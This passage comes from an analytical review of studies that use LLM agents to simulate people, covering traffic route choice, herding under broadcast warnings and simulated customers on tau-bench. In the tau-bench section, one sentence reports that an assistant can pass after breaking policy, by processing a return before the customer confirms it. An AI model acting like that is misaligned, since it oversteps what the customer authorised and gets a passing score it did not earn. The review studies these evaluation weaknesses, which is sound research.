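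CitySim's agents have richer personalities and more elaborate reasoning than AgentSociety's. This brought their trips closer to the right length, but they left home too rarely. Because they had long-term goals and hobbies, they looked for very specific destinations, such as a place to watch birds instead of a park, and they took longer to decide and spent more time at home.

Some of these errors come from the rest of the system rather than the LLM. AgentSociety's software could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, whether or not it served food. More than half of the 223,149 places on the Paris map were objects such as benches, bins and bicycle stands. Some car travel times were rough guesses. A planner who uses the whole system gets the wrong trips whatever the cause, but a researcher who wants to know whether LLMs choose like people has to separate the LLM's errors from the rest.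 One result in the study comes close to separating them. AgentSociety picks the final destination with a formula that favours nearby places in dense areas, while CitySim leaves more of that choice to the LLM. The formula was better at reproducing where and when people gather.

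## Eight ways of describing the past to LLM drivers

An LLM has no memory of yesterday's trip, so a program has to describe it in the prompt. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested how much this description affects what the agents do. They reran a human experiment with 18 GPT-4o agents in place of people, using eight formats for the agents' history.

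### A bridge that slows everybody down

In the human experiment, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009, *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*) had groups of 18 people choose routes for 40 rounds on each of two networks. The simpler network has two routes, each with a narrow road and a wide road. The narrow road comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. A driver loses 10 points for every driver on the narrow road they take, and always loses 210 on a wide road. Each driver on a route with n drivers therefore loses 10n + 210 points, so in user equilibrium nine drivers take each route and everyone loses 300.

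The other network adds a free bridge from the end of one narrow road to the start of the other, so drivers who cross it avoid both wide roads. A narrow road costs only 180 points even with all 18 drivers on it, so crossing the bridge costs at least 30 points less than either of the other routes, whatever the other drivers do. In equilibrium, all 18 drivers cross the bridge and each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360, a fifth more than without the bridge.

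This is Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) reports that it occurs in his original example only at intermediate levels of traffic. The same is true here, since the bridge would make trips cheaper with fewer than 14 drivers and nobody would use it with more than 42. Nagurney and Nagurney also describe real cases, such as a new street in Stuttgart that made congestion worse until the city closed it, though most of the field evidence is anecdotal.

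The players in the 2009 experiment did fall into the trap, with an average of 14.8 of the 18 crossing the bridge. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, note that players switched to the bridge only gradually and that traffic kept varying throughout.

### The eight formats

Goodyear and colleagues adapted the instructions for the human players and changed three things about the history that followed them:

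- **Full chat or summary.** A full chat contains every earlier message, including the agent's own past reasoning. A summary lists only the choice and result of each round.
- **Payoff or regret.** The payoff is 400 points minus the cost of the trip. Regret is how much the agent would have saved on the best route, given what the others did.
- **Own choices or everyone's.** The history either leaves out the other drivers or gives the number on each route.

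Suppose an agent was one of 13 drivers on the lower route. It paid 340, so its payoff was 60. It would have paid 270 as the sixth driver on the upper route, so its regret was 70.

In the two-route network, an agent can work out from its own payoff how many drivers took each route. A payoff of 60 means a cost of 340, so 13 drivers took its route and five took the other. If the history for this network already gives payoffs, adding everyone's choices makes it longer without adding information, so any change in behaviour comes from the presentation.

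### Herds that average to equilibrium

The table gives the results for both networks. It also includes two learning algorithms that Goodyear and colleagues ran for comparison.

| History in the prompt | Two routes: average on upper route | Two routes: standard deviation | With bridge: average number crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat, payoff, everyone's choices | 9.03 | 7.26 | 4.74 |
| Full chat, payoff, own choices | 8.97 | 7.24 | 8.25 |
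| Full chat, regret, everyone's choices | 8.98 | 6.71 | 9.90 |
| Full chat, regret, own choices | 8.79 | 7.99 | 17.52 |
| Summary, payoff, everyone's choices | 8.90 | 3.52 | 10.88 |
| Summary, payoff, own choices | 9.35 | 2.27 | 15.90 |
| Summary, regret, everyone's choices | 8.75 | 2.94 | 17.36 |
| Summary, regret, own choices | 7.86 | 2.11 | 17.71 |
| Multiplicative weights (algorithm) | 9.01 | – | 13.87 |
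| EXP3 (algorithm) | 9.01 | – | 13.81 |
| People | 9.02 | – | 14.82 |
| User equilibrium | 9 | 0 | 18 |

Goodyear and colleagues label the figures in the third column as standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average over several runs. That label can't be right, because the paper's other results imply at least three runs, and the standard error of a number between 0 and 18 then can't exceed 6. The figures fit the standard deviation from round to round. The algorithms' published figures, about 0.01, evidently measure something else, so the two sets are not comparable.

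On the two-route network, the average number of drivers on each route was within about one of the equilibrium for every format, and much closer for most. But in a typical round with full-chat prompts, only about 15 per cent of the agents were on the less-used route, compared with about 40 per cent with summaries and 50 per cent in equilibrium.

The reason is the kind of herding that Wang and colleagues saw in their GPT-4o agents. If 15 drivers take the upper route and three the lower, and the numbers are reversed in the next round, each route averages nine drivers and a cost of 300 over the two rounds. But in each round, 15 of the 18 drivers are on the route that costs 360, so the average cost per driver is 340.

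For some learners, this kind of match is guaranteed. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied drivers who use multiplicative weights, a rule that lowers the probability of a route in proportion to how costly it has been. Let x_t be the share of drivers on route 1 in round t, b the equilibrium share, and L_t = ln(x_t/(1 − x_t)) the logarithm of the odds of taking route 1. The rule gives

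L_{t+1} = L_t − a(x_t − b),

where a is larger when there are more drivers or they learn faster. Adding this up over T rounds gives

average of (x_t − b) = (L_1 − L_{T+1}) / (aT).

As long as L stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, however much traffic swings. Chotibut and colleagues prove that with enough traffic on two equal roads, almost all drivers end up switching back and forth together. If each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, the average trip then takes nearly twice as long as at equilibrium. On unequal roads, traffic can become chaotic, but its average over time still converges exactly to the equilibrium.

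LLM agents don't follow this formula, but in their results too, an average near nine doesn't mean steady traffic. The three formats with averages closest to nine are all full-chat formats, and their traffic swings widely. The format with the average furthest from nine, a summary of the agent's own choices and regrets, has the smallest swings. Ranking the formats by how close their averages are to nine almost exactly reverses their ranking by steadiness.

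Goodyear and colleagues suggest that full-chat agents react too much to the last round. One such agent predicted that many drivers would leave the crowded upper route for the lower one, but then switched to the lower route too. Wang and colleagues' prompt also emphasized the previous day's travel times, which may have caused some of the herding they saw.

With summaries, 40 per cent of drivers take the less-used route, about the same as the 41 per cent expected if drivers tossed coins. Summaries stop the herding, but by this measure they don't bring drivers closer to equilibrium than chance would. The paper compares the agents with the human players only on their average route choices, so it's unclear which format makes the agents' choices fluctuate most like people's.

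### Closer to equilibrium, further from people

The bridge separates the formats even on averages. The number of agents crossing it ranges from 4.7 to 17.7, although the LLM, the road and the instructions are the same. (The published averages for full chat with own regret add up to 18.4 drivers, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

The format closest to equilibrium is again the summary of an agent's own choices and regrets, with 17.7 agents on the bridge. People averaged 14.8, and the format closest to them is the summary of an agent's own choices and payoffs, with 15.9. Replacing payoffs with regrets in that summary would move the result closer to equilibrium (from 2.1 drivers away to 0.3) but further from people (from 1.1 away to 2.9).

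This is because every agent that avoids the bridge gets a regret of at least 30 points, while an agent that crosses it always gets zero. Agents can therefore see from the prompt which route was best, whereas people had to work this out for themselves. This helps a researcher who wants agents to play well, but it is a bad way to make them resemble commuters, who rarely learn exactly how long another route would have taken.

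Both algorithms came slightly closer to the human average than any LLM format did. Multiplicative weights was off by 0.95 drivers, EXP3 by 1.01 and the best LLM format by 1.08. The margin is too narrow to show that the algorithms are better, but it does show that a simple algorithm can match the human average about as closely as an LLM. EXP3's figure is suspect. At its stated exploration rate of 0.75, the standard version picks each of the three routes at least a quarter of the time, so no more than nine drivers should cross the bridge on average.

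The figure for multiplicative weights fits its published settings, but it averages over a long rise in bridge use. Its drivers start with equal odds of taking each of the three routes, which puts about six of them on the bridge. By round 40 the formula puts about 17 there. A faster learning rate would have raised the average and a slower one would have lowered it, so how close it comes to the figure for people depends on the learning rate, which Goodyear and colleagues chose to make the algorithm converge within 40 rounds, not to match people.

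### Whether to build the bridge

Planners would want to know whether the bridge makes trips cheaper or dearer. The averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate this. Without the bridge, when 9 + d drivers take one route and 9 − d the other, the average trip costs

300 + (10/9)d² points,

and a similar calculation works with the bridge.

In all four full-chat formats, the bridge appears to help. The average trip costs 350 to 371 points without it and about 325 to 355 with it. In all four summary formats, the bridge raises the average cost from 306–314 points to 319–358. Rapoport and colleagues found that people's earnings fell sharply when they had the bridge, so only the summary formats gave the right direction.

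The full-chat agents wasted so much by herding on two routes that adding a third could only help. A planner could not have predicted this from their average split on the original network, which was almost perfect, as was the average split of the agents given summaries.

The estimates assume that the published spreads are standard deviations. But Goodyear and colleagues also report that, compared with full chats, summaries led to much higher payoffs without the bridge and generally lower payoffs with it, which is consistent with the estimates.

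### Hiding the other drivers' choices

The formats can also be used to test an intervention, because Gisches and Rapoport had already varied what human drivers could see. They put 180 students into ten groups of 18, on a larger network with four original routes and two new ones created by free links. Players in half of the groups saw everyone's choices, while the rest saw only their own payoff and how many others had taken their route.

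In equilibrium, all 18 players would take the new routes. On average, 14.0 did so when they saw everything and 13.1 when they saw only their own results. The groups with less information also approached equilibrium more slowly. Players differed greatly under both conditions. In one typical group, a player never changed route in 60 rounds on either network, while four others changed almost every round.

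The LLM agents responded in the opposite direction. Hiding the other drivers' choices put 3.5 and 7.6 more drivers on the bridge with full chats, and 5.0 and 0.4 more with summaries. The two networks differ, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, but an LLM simulation would have wrongly predicted what happens when a traffic app stops showing drivers how busy the other roads are.

This also makes it hard to choose a format on principle, even the obvious principle of showing agents what the people saw. Players in the 2009 experiment learned everyone's choices and costs, which corresponds to the formats with payoffs and everyone's choices. When the bridge is available, only 4.7 or 10.9 agents use it under those formats, and the full-chat version is further from people's behavior than any other format.

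### Prompt format as a hidden parameter

In an ordinary traffic model, the modeller would have to report and justify any parameter that could move bridge use from 4.7 to 17.7 drivers. A prompt format has the same effect but usually looks like a programming detail. Goodyear and colleagues note that earlier studies of LLMs in repeated games each presented the history in their own way, which makes their results hard to compare.

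The problem extends beyond traffic. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had LLMs simulate the answers of 85 people to two psychological questionnaires, using 252 combinations of model, temperature, personal details and prompt layout. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated people, depending on the combination. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. Some of this variation would occur with any small sample, since two halves of the human group also differed a lot. But Cummins found that combinations that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so it is risky to choose a combination because it fits one measure.

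The drivers illustrate that risk. A researcher who tried all eight formats on the two-route network and kept the one whose average was closest to the human 9.02 would choose the full chat with payoffs and everyone's choices, which averaged 9.03. On the bridge network, that format differs from the human result by ten drivers. A fairer procedure would choose the format that best matches human records from one network, including how much traffic varied and how often people switched, and then test it unchanged on another. The researcher should also report the results of the rejected formats.

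Goodyear and colleagues' advice to use summaries, regrets and the agent's own choices is sound for their purpose, which was to find formats that lead to stable equilibrium play rather than to imitate people. *State Design Matters* (2026) likewise found that summarising the history improves LLMs' performance on other tasks that require a series of decisions.

The traffic results come from a single LLM, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Newer ones may herd less or depend less on the format, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better stand-ins for people. A driver who compares the costs carefully can see before the first round that the bridge is always cheaper. If 18 capable agents all did so, they would match the equilibrium exactly from the first round, whereas the human players moved toward it gradually over 40 rounds.

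## One added warning that separates LLM drivers from people

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave the same traffic broadcasts to LLM agents and to people. Each driver chose between two identical roads. A road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it, so in user equilibrium half the drivers take each road and every trip lasts 60 minutes.

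### Four broadcasts

The main runs had 50 agents, each a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. A program assigned roads at random on day 1, and the agents chose for the next 59 days. Each prompt contained the rules, the roads the agent had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and one of three attitudes to slow traffic for the agent to adopt. It also included an instruction to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information.

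The four conditions differed only in the day's broadcast. One had no broadcast, another gave yesterday's travel times on both roads, and a third gave a tip naming the less crowded road. The fourth followed the tip with a one-sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the named road might become congested.

Ezaki and colleagues ran each condition ten times. In the table, the "quieter road" is the road named in the tip, the one that had fewer drivers the day before. Imbalance is the average distance of a road's share of drivers from one half, so it is 0 for an even split and 0.5 when everyone takes the same road.

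| Broadcast | Drivers taking the quieter road | Imbalance | Switching rate | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.48 | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 0.23 | 66% | 71 |
| Tip | 54% | 0.13 | 71% | 64 |
| Tip with warning | 4% | 0.47 | 7% | 95 |
| Coin tosses, for comparison | 50% | 0.06 | 50% | 61 |

A researcher who tested only the plain tip would have found agents within four minutes of user equilibrium. With the added sentence, about 96 per cent of them took the same road. When 47 drivers are on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95 minutes. Any one of the 47 could have cut it to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did. Ezaki and colleagues extended these ten runs to day 100, and none recovered.

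In the run that Ezaki and colleagues analysed, 89 per cent of the reasons agents gave under the warning mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Each is a bad reason only because nearly every other agent has it too, so a rater who read one on its own would probably find it believable.

### Two ways to lose time

The lost minutes have two sources, which a short derivation separates. If a share p of the drivers takes the first road, the average trip takes

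T = p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

Let f be the share on the quieter road. That road is either the first or the second, so f is either p or 1 − p, and (f − ½)² = (p − ½)² in both cases. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Over many days, leaving out those that follow an exact tie, this gives

average T = 60 + 160(average f − ½)² + 160 Var(f).

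The middle term is the travel time added by a lasting bias towards or away from the quieter road. The last term is the time added by day-to-day variation in f. Under the warning, bias adds about 34 minutes and variation adds 0.2. Without any broadcast, a bias in the opposite direction also adds about 34 minutes. Nearly all the agents take yesterday's quieter road every morning, whereas under the warning nearly all of them avoid it. The average trip takes almost the same time in both cases, and they can be told apart only by the switching rate or f itself.

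Under the plain tip, bias adds just 0.4 minutes and variation adds about 4. If the agents had chosen by coin toss, variation would have added 0.8 minutes, so their traffic fluctuated more than chance would produce, even when it was near balance.

### People given the same warning

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online to play 40 rounds in twelve rooms of 20, with higher earnings for shorter trips. Players in six rooms saw yesterday's travel times, and players in the other six saw the tip with the warning. The table compares them with groups of 20 GPT agents. The researchers measured individual differences by the share of rounds in which each driver took the quieter road. The "spread" is the standard deviation of that share across drivers, and the last column shows how well a driver's share in the first half of the game predicts their share in the second half.

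| 20 drivers | Average trip (minutes) | Taking the quieter road | Spread between drivers | Spread expected if drivers were identical | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, travel times | 62.0 | 51% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| People, tip with warning | 61.8 | 51% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| GPT agents, travel times | 73 | 71% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| GPT agents, tip with warning | 96 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

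Imbalance in the human rooms was 0.09 under both broadcasts. Twenty coin-tossers would have an expected imbalance of 0.088 and an average trip of 62.0 minutes, so these totals aren't enough to tell people from coin-tossers.

The individual figures can distinguish people from coin-tossers. Coin-tossers differ from one another only by luck, which over about 30 rounds produces a spread of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 0.09. The spread among people was about three times as large, and most of those who often took the quieter road in the first half of the game, or avoided it, did the same in the second half.

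As in Bonn, a mix of opposite habits should keep traffic steady, here steadier than coin tosses would. If drivers choose independently and driver i takes the quieter road with probability q_i, the variance of the number of drivers on it is

N × [q̄(1 − q̄) − Var(q)],

where q̄ is the average of the q_i. With the published spreads, corrected for luck, the human rooms should have lost about 1.5 minutes to variation, against 2.0 for coin-tossers. They actually lost 1.8 to 2.0. The difference is small and may be partly chance, but it suggests that people's choices also moved together slightly. Their close match with coin tosses would then be a coincidence, in which persistent differences and shared movements roughly cancelled out.

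The GPT agents differed from people mainly in that almost all of them adopted the same strategy. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the quieter road in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people. The agents' strategy is also common among people. Of the 119 people who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 38 said that they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said that they usually took the other road because they expected people to switch.

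No human group received the tip without the warning, so nobody knows how the warning alone affects people. The experiment does show that people and agents behave very differently when given the same warning. Ezaki and colleagues caution that the human and agent runs took place at different times and with different incentives, and that a game with two identical roads and immediate feedback is a narrow test.

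A more serious difference is that the agents were told to consider other drivers' reactions, while the people were not. This may have exaggerated the agents' response to the warning. It can't be the whole explanation, because the agents got the same instruction with the plain tip and stayed near balance.

### Why similar agents fail together

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which studies a game about choosing whether to visit a crowded bar, attributes herding to correlated choices among agents that reason alike. If q is each agent's probability of taking the quieter road and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' choices, then

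Var(f) = [q(1 − q)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For Ezaki and colleagues' 50 agents under the plain tip, the variance was 5.3 times what independent choices would give, which implies a correlation ρ of only 0.09. Nobody would notice a correlation that weak by watching two agents, but among 50 it makes traffic much less steady. The warning worsened traffic through the bias term instead, because the agents all leaned the same way and so didn't offset one another.

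LLM agents also vary less than people in other games. In a shared-resource game, *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified 92 per cent of Claude agents, 95 per cent of Nova agents and all Llama agents as the same cooperative type. In human samples from a related game, about 30 per cent of people are free riders. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a number-guessing game in which an LLM reproduced people's most popular guesses but made the less popular ones far too rarely.

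Ezaki and colleagues created some diversity by warning only part of a group. With 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when all of them received yesterday's travel times, 95 when all received the warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the rest received the travel times. About 70 per cent of agents take the quieter road after seeing travel times and 4 per cent do after the warning, so warning about 30 per cent of them should bring the overall share on that road to one half.

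This is a useful lesson for anyone who broadcasts to AI agents. But a balance that a modeller arranges this way is no evidence that the agents are like people. The same is true of the inertia in the bottleneck prompt.

### Other models and more reasoning

The extent of the damage depends on the model. The next table gives averages over five runs of 50 agents for each broadcast.

| Model and setting | Average trip, tip (minutes) | Average trip, tip with warning | Taking the quieter road, tip | Taking the quieter road, tip with warning |
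|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92 | 90 | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% |

In every row but one, the warning led fewer agents to take the quieter road and lengthened the average trip. Reasoning weakened the effect on GPT-5.4 mini but did not remove it. One rewording of the warning left the result unchanged, while another reduced the average trip to 83 minutes.

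Closeness to equilibrium under the plain tip did not predict how much the warning lengthened trips. GPT-5.4 mini with medium reasoning came closest to the 60-minute equilibrium, but the warning added 12 minutes to its trips. With low reasoning, the same model started five minutes further from equilibrium, and the warning added only three minutes.

Results from GPT-6 Luna, the newer model, show why a researcher has to compare the outcomes themselves as well as how much the warning changes them. At Luna's default setting, the warning made almost no difference because nearly all the agents were already avoiding the quieter road. If the warning makes no difference to people either, Luna would match the human effect almost exactly, even though its drivers spent half an hour longer on the road than people do.

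### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), where he argued that a model's success in forecasting is no evidence that it can evaluate a new policy. Economic models summarise how people and firms have been making decisions. Those decisions depend on the circumstances people expect, and a new policy changes those circumstances. People then make decisions differently, so a model fitted to their old behaviour goes wrong.

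One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy this year instead of next. Under simple assumptions, Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts a year on average and is then absent for five would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

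A second experiment by Ezaki and colleagues has the same structure. They put people and GPT agents together in 24 rooms of 20 players and gave everyone the tip with the warning. People knew that some players were AI, but not how many. When 15 of the 20 were agents, the agents avoided the quieter road as before, while the share of people taking it rose from 62 per cent in the first few rounds to 95 per cent in the last ten. People's trips averaged 43.5 minutes, and the agents' trips averaged 80.2.

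Suppose a modeller had simulated the all-human rooms perfectly and assumed that people would go on taking the quieter road 51 per cent of the time. The forecast for the mixed rooms would have been an average trip of about 80 minutes. The actual average was 71, because people changed their behaviour when the traffic around them changed. (The rooms with more people filled first, and Ezaki and colleagues completed some rooms after seeing earlier results, so the exact effect of the number of agents is less certain than the direction.)

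To answer Lucas's objection, a simulation needs agents that adapt to policy changes as people do. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) recommends LLM agents because they can read about a new policy and respond to it. The GPT agents did respond to the warning at once, where a traditional model would have ignored it, but their response made the forecast worse. In the mixed rooms they then failed to adapt when their trips took almost twice as long as those on the other road.

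How often the critique matters in practice is an empirical question. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Lindé argued in 2001 that the usual test could not detect the problem in small samples, while Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. For LLM simulations, early evidence suggests that it matters a good deal.

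Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. Their three LLMs were almost as accurate as regressions in reproducing people's answers, but about twice as inaccurate in estimating how much each message or exercise changed those answers. Across countries, accuracy on answers was barely related to accuracy on effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

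Li and Ji also chose a prompt by how well it reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The LLMs they used are old, but a careful modeller without experimental data would choose a prompt the same way today.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that more data from undisturbed conditions can't always help. In its example, two players each pick 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then pick again, and they succeed if their second picks agree. Normally both repeat their first pick, so they succeed half the time. The intervention lets player 2 see player 1's first pick. A human player 2 copies it and always succeeds, while a simulated player 2 picks the opposite and always fails. Without the intervention, the human and simulated versions behave identically, so no amount of data could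 tell them apart. Even with it, each player still picks 0 half the time, so the difference shows only in the combination of their picks.

Zheng and colleagues also tested LLMs on 30 tasks based on classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the direction of an effect outright, but only 0.453 when it simulated the participants. An LLM that can predict how people respond may therefore still simulate them poorly.

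### Choosing an intervention that people respond to

Intervention tests can also be too easy. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that when people barely respond to an intervention, a simulation that ignores it will match them. Suppose a simulation passes if its effect is statistically equivalent to the human effect within a margin δ. If the human estimate is b, with standard error SE, a fake simulation that always reports zero passes whenever

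|b| + 1.645 SE < δ.

Researchers can check this before running any simulation. In 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.81 with the human effects, and 58 of its 156 predictions passed at the chosen margin. The fake simulation also passed on 42 of those 58. The other 16 are the evidence that GPT-4 was predicting a response, since we would expect fewer than two such passes from a simulation with no response.

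Ezaki and colleagues' human rooms have the same weakness. Imbalance differed by only 0.005 between the two broadcasts (95 per cent interval −0.016 to 0.006), so agents that ignored the broadcasts and chose at random would also pass. The GPT agents' failure is informative because their imbalance rose by 0.23, but a pass would barely help distinguish human-like agents from random ones, since its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

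The mixed rooms offer a harder test because people responded strongly in them. A simulated person should learn to take the quieter road nearly every time in a room with 15 avoidant agents, but not when among people. Coin-tossers would fail this test, but a simple program that learns from its travel times would probably pass, since the quieter road was reliably faster. Ezaki and colleagues also ran such a program with 50 drivers who received yesterday's travel times. Its drivers kept switching roads, and their trips averaged 91 minutes, compared with 62 for people given the same information. A test that used both situations could therefore rule out both coin-tossers and the learning program.

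## Replacing the simulated customer with people on τ-bench

On a road, congestion corrects many of the drivers' mistakes, because a crowded route becomes slow and gives drivers a reason to leave it. Simulated drivers can therefore produce the right split of traffic between routes even if their reasoning is quite unlike people's. A conversation between one customer and one AI assistant has no similar mechanism to correct a simulated customer who is unnaturally polite or recites an order number before anyone asks for it. If every simulated customer is a little too easy to serve, the errors add up, and the assistant's measured success rate is too high.

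Evaluators also have no theory like Wardrop's or Vickrey's that predicts what share of customers an assistant should satisfy. The nearest equivalent to an equilibrium is the assistant's success rate with people, which evaluators have to measure. This rate is a better benchmark in one respect, because it comes from people's behaviour rather than assumptions about it. But it has sampling error, applies to only one assistant, and depends on which people take part.

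### From the first message to the score

In τ-bench's shop, the assistant has a policy document and 15 tools for reading and changing the shop's records. The customer can't see the tool calls. To help Mei Davis, the simulated customer with the water bottle, pet bed and office chair, the assistant has to find her order, look up the prices and notice a rule that customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. Returning the bottle saves her $54.04 and the exchange saves her $41.64. To score 1, the assistant has to tell her both figures and, when she picks the return, process it without changing anything else in the database.

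The customer can cause the assistant to score 0 even if it does nothing wrong. The assistant may never mention $41.64 if she forgets to ask what each option would save, and the database ends up in the wrong state if she settles for the exchange. The assistant can also score 1 after breaking the policy, as Yao and colleagues point out, for example by processing the return before she has confirmed it.

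### 451 people play the customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer on all 165 tasks. The 451 participants, all living in the United States, read the task instructions and typed the customer's messages. Three people attempted each task, and the assistant was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 LLMs play the customer with the same assistant on the same tasks. Four of these LLMs had been trained specifically to imitate users or sound human.

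The assistant solved 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The sampling error on 495 human conversations is about four points either way, so chance can't explain the largest gap, even though it was picked from 31. The assistant succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose LLMs than with people, but less often with all four specialised models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the specialised models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to realistic behaviour. A researcher could therefore get close to 63.6 per cent by mixing simulated customers who are too easy to help with ones who are confused.

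The human rate may be a little high. The researchers kept only the human conversations that an LLM judge passed as responsible role-play. This filter removes spam, but it may also remove some of the carelessness that makes real customers hard to serve.

### The index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a "User-Sim Index" from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite expression. If a feature has the value M for the simulated customers and H for people, its score is

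100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

People were polite in 15.3 per cent of their messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 49.0 per cent, so GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness.

The fifth score measures how closely the simulated outcomes match the human ones. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the simulated and human success rates at each level, and average these differences, weighting each level by its number of tasks. An average difference of 10 points gives a score of 90. For the sixth score, they compare the LLM's ratings of the assistant with the participants' ratings.

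| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Outcome gap (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
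| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31, at 76.0. The realistic maximum is 92.7, the score that groups of people get when compared with one another.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outcomes are as close to people's as one human group's are to another's, but its average on the four behavioural scores is the third lowest of the 31 LLMs. GPT-5.1 ranks second on behaviour and 26th on outcomes. Across all 31, the rank correlation between the behavioural average and closeness of outcomes, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.13. A developer can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a simulator behaves like a customer from the fact that it gets the success rate right. Noise may hide part of the relationship, since three human conversations per task provide only an imprecise baseline.

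### Four differences in behaviour

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each play a customer trying to return an air purifier. When the assistant asks for identification, the person types only a name and ZIP code, fails the check, and tries again with a user ID. Later, when asked which order it was, the person answers "I am not sure." GPT-4o writes in full sentences, confirms the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message, and thanks the assistant. GPT-4o finishes in three turns, while the person needs eight.

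Zhou and colleagues picked that example to illustrate a pattern. These are some of the averages behind it:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Style: messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style: polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information: strings that look like identifiers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification: messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
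| Reaction to errors: messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

UserLM-8B is one of the specialised models. People also used more accusatory language than the simulated customers, while GPT-4o tended to apologise and suggest something else. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the assistant in "easy mode". That is plausible, but they didn't test which behaviours raise the success rate, and the correlation of 0.13 suggests the link is not simple. Their program searched all the customer's messages for certain words and phrases, so the last row of the table covers changes of strategy in general, not just those that followed a mistake by the assistant.

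These behavioural measures are all population averages, so they have the same weakness as an average split between two roads. Suppose GPT-4o played 37 per cent of the customers and UserLM-8B the rest. Together they would express uncertainty in 7.3 per cent of messages and score a perfect 100 on that feature, although one model expresses uncertainty twice as often as people and the other less than half as often.

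A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested how much such measures can miss. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, they simulated users who ask an assistant to build things such as websites and games, then deliberately broke the simulation in ten ways. For example, they swapped the user's goal for another, removed the user's requirements, or told the user to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. It comes from customer service, which puts it at some disadvantage, but three other methods taken from elsewhere caught five or six.

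One of the faults cut conversations short, which made the simulated users look more human. They normally talked for longer than people do, so the shorter conversations brought their average length closer to the human one and raised their scores on some of the measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had designed. But these users also had less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections.
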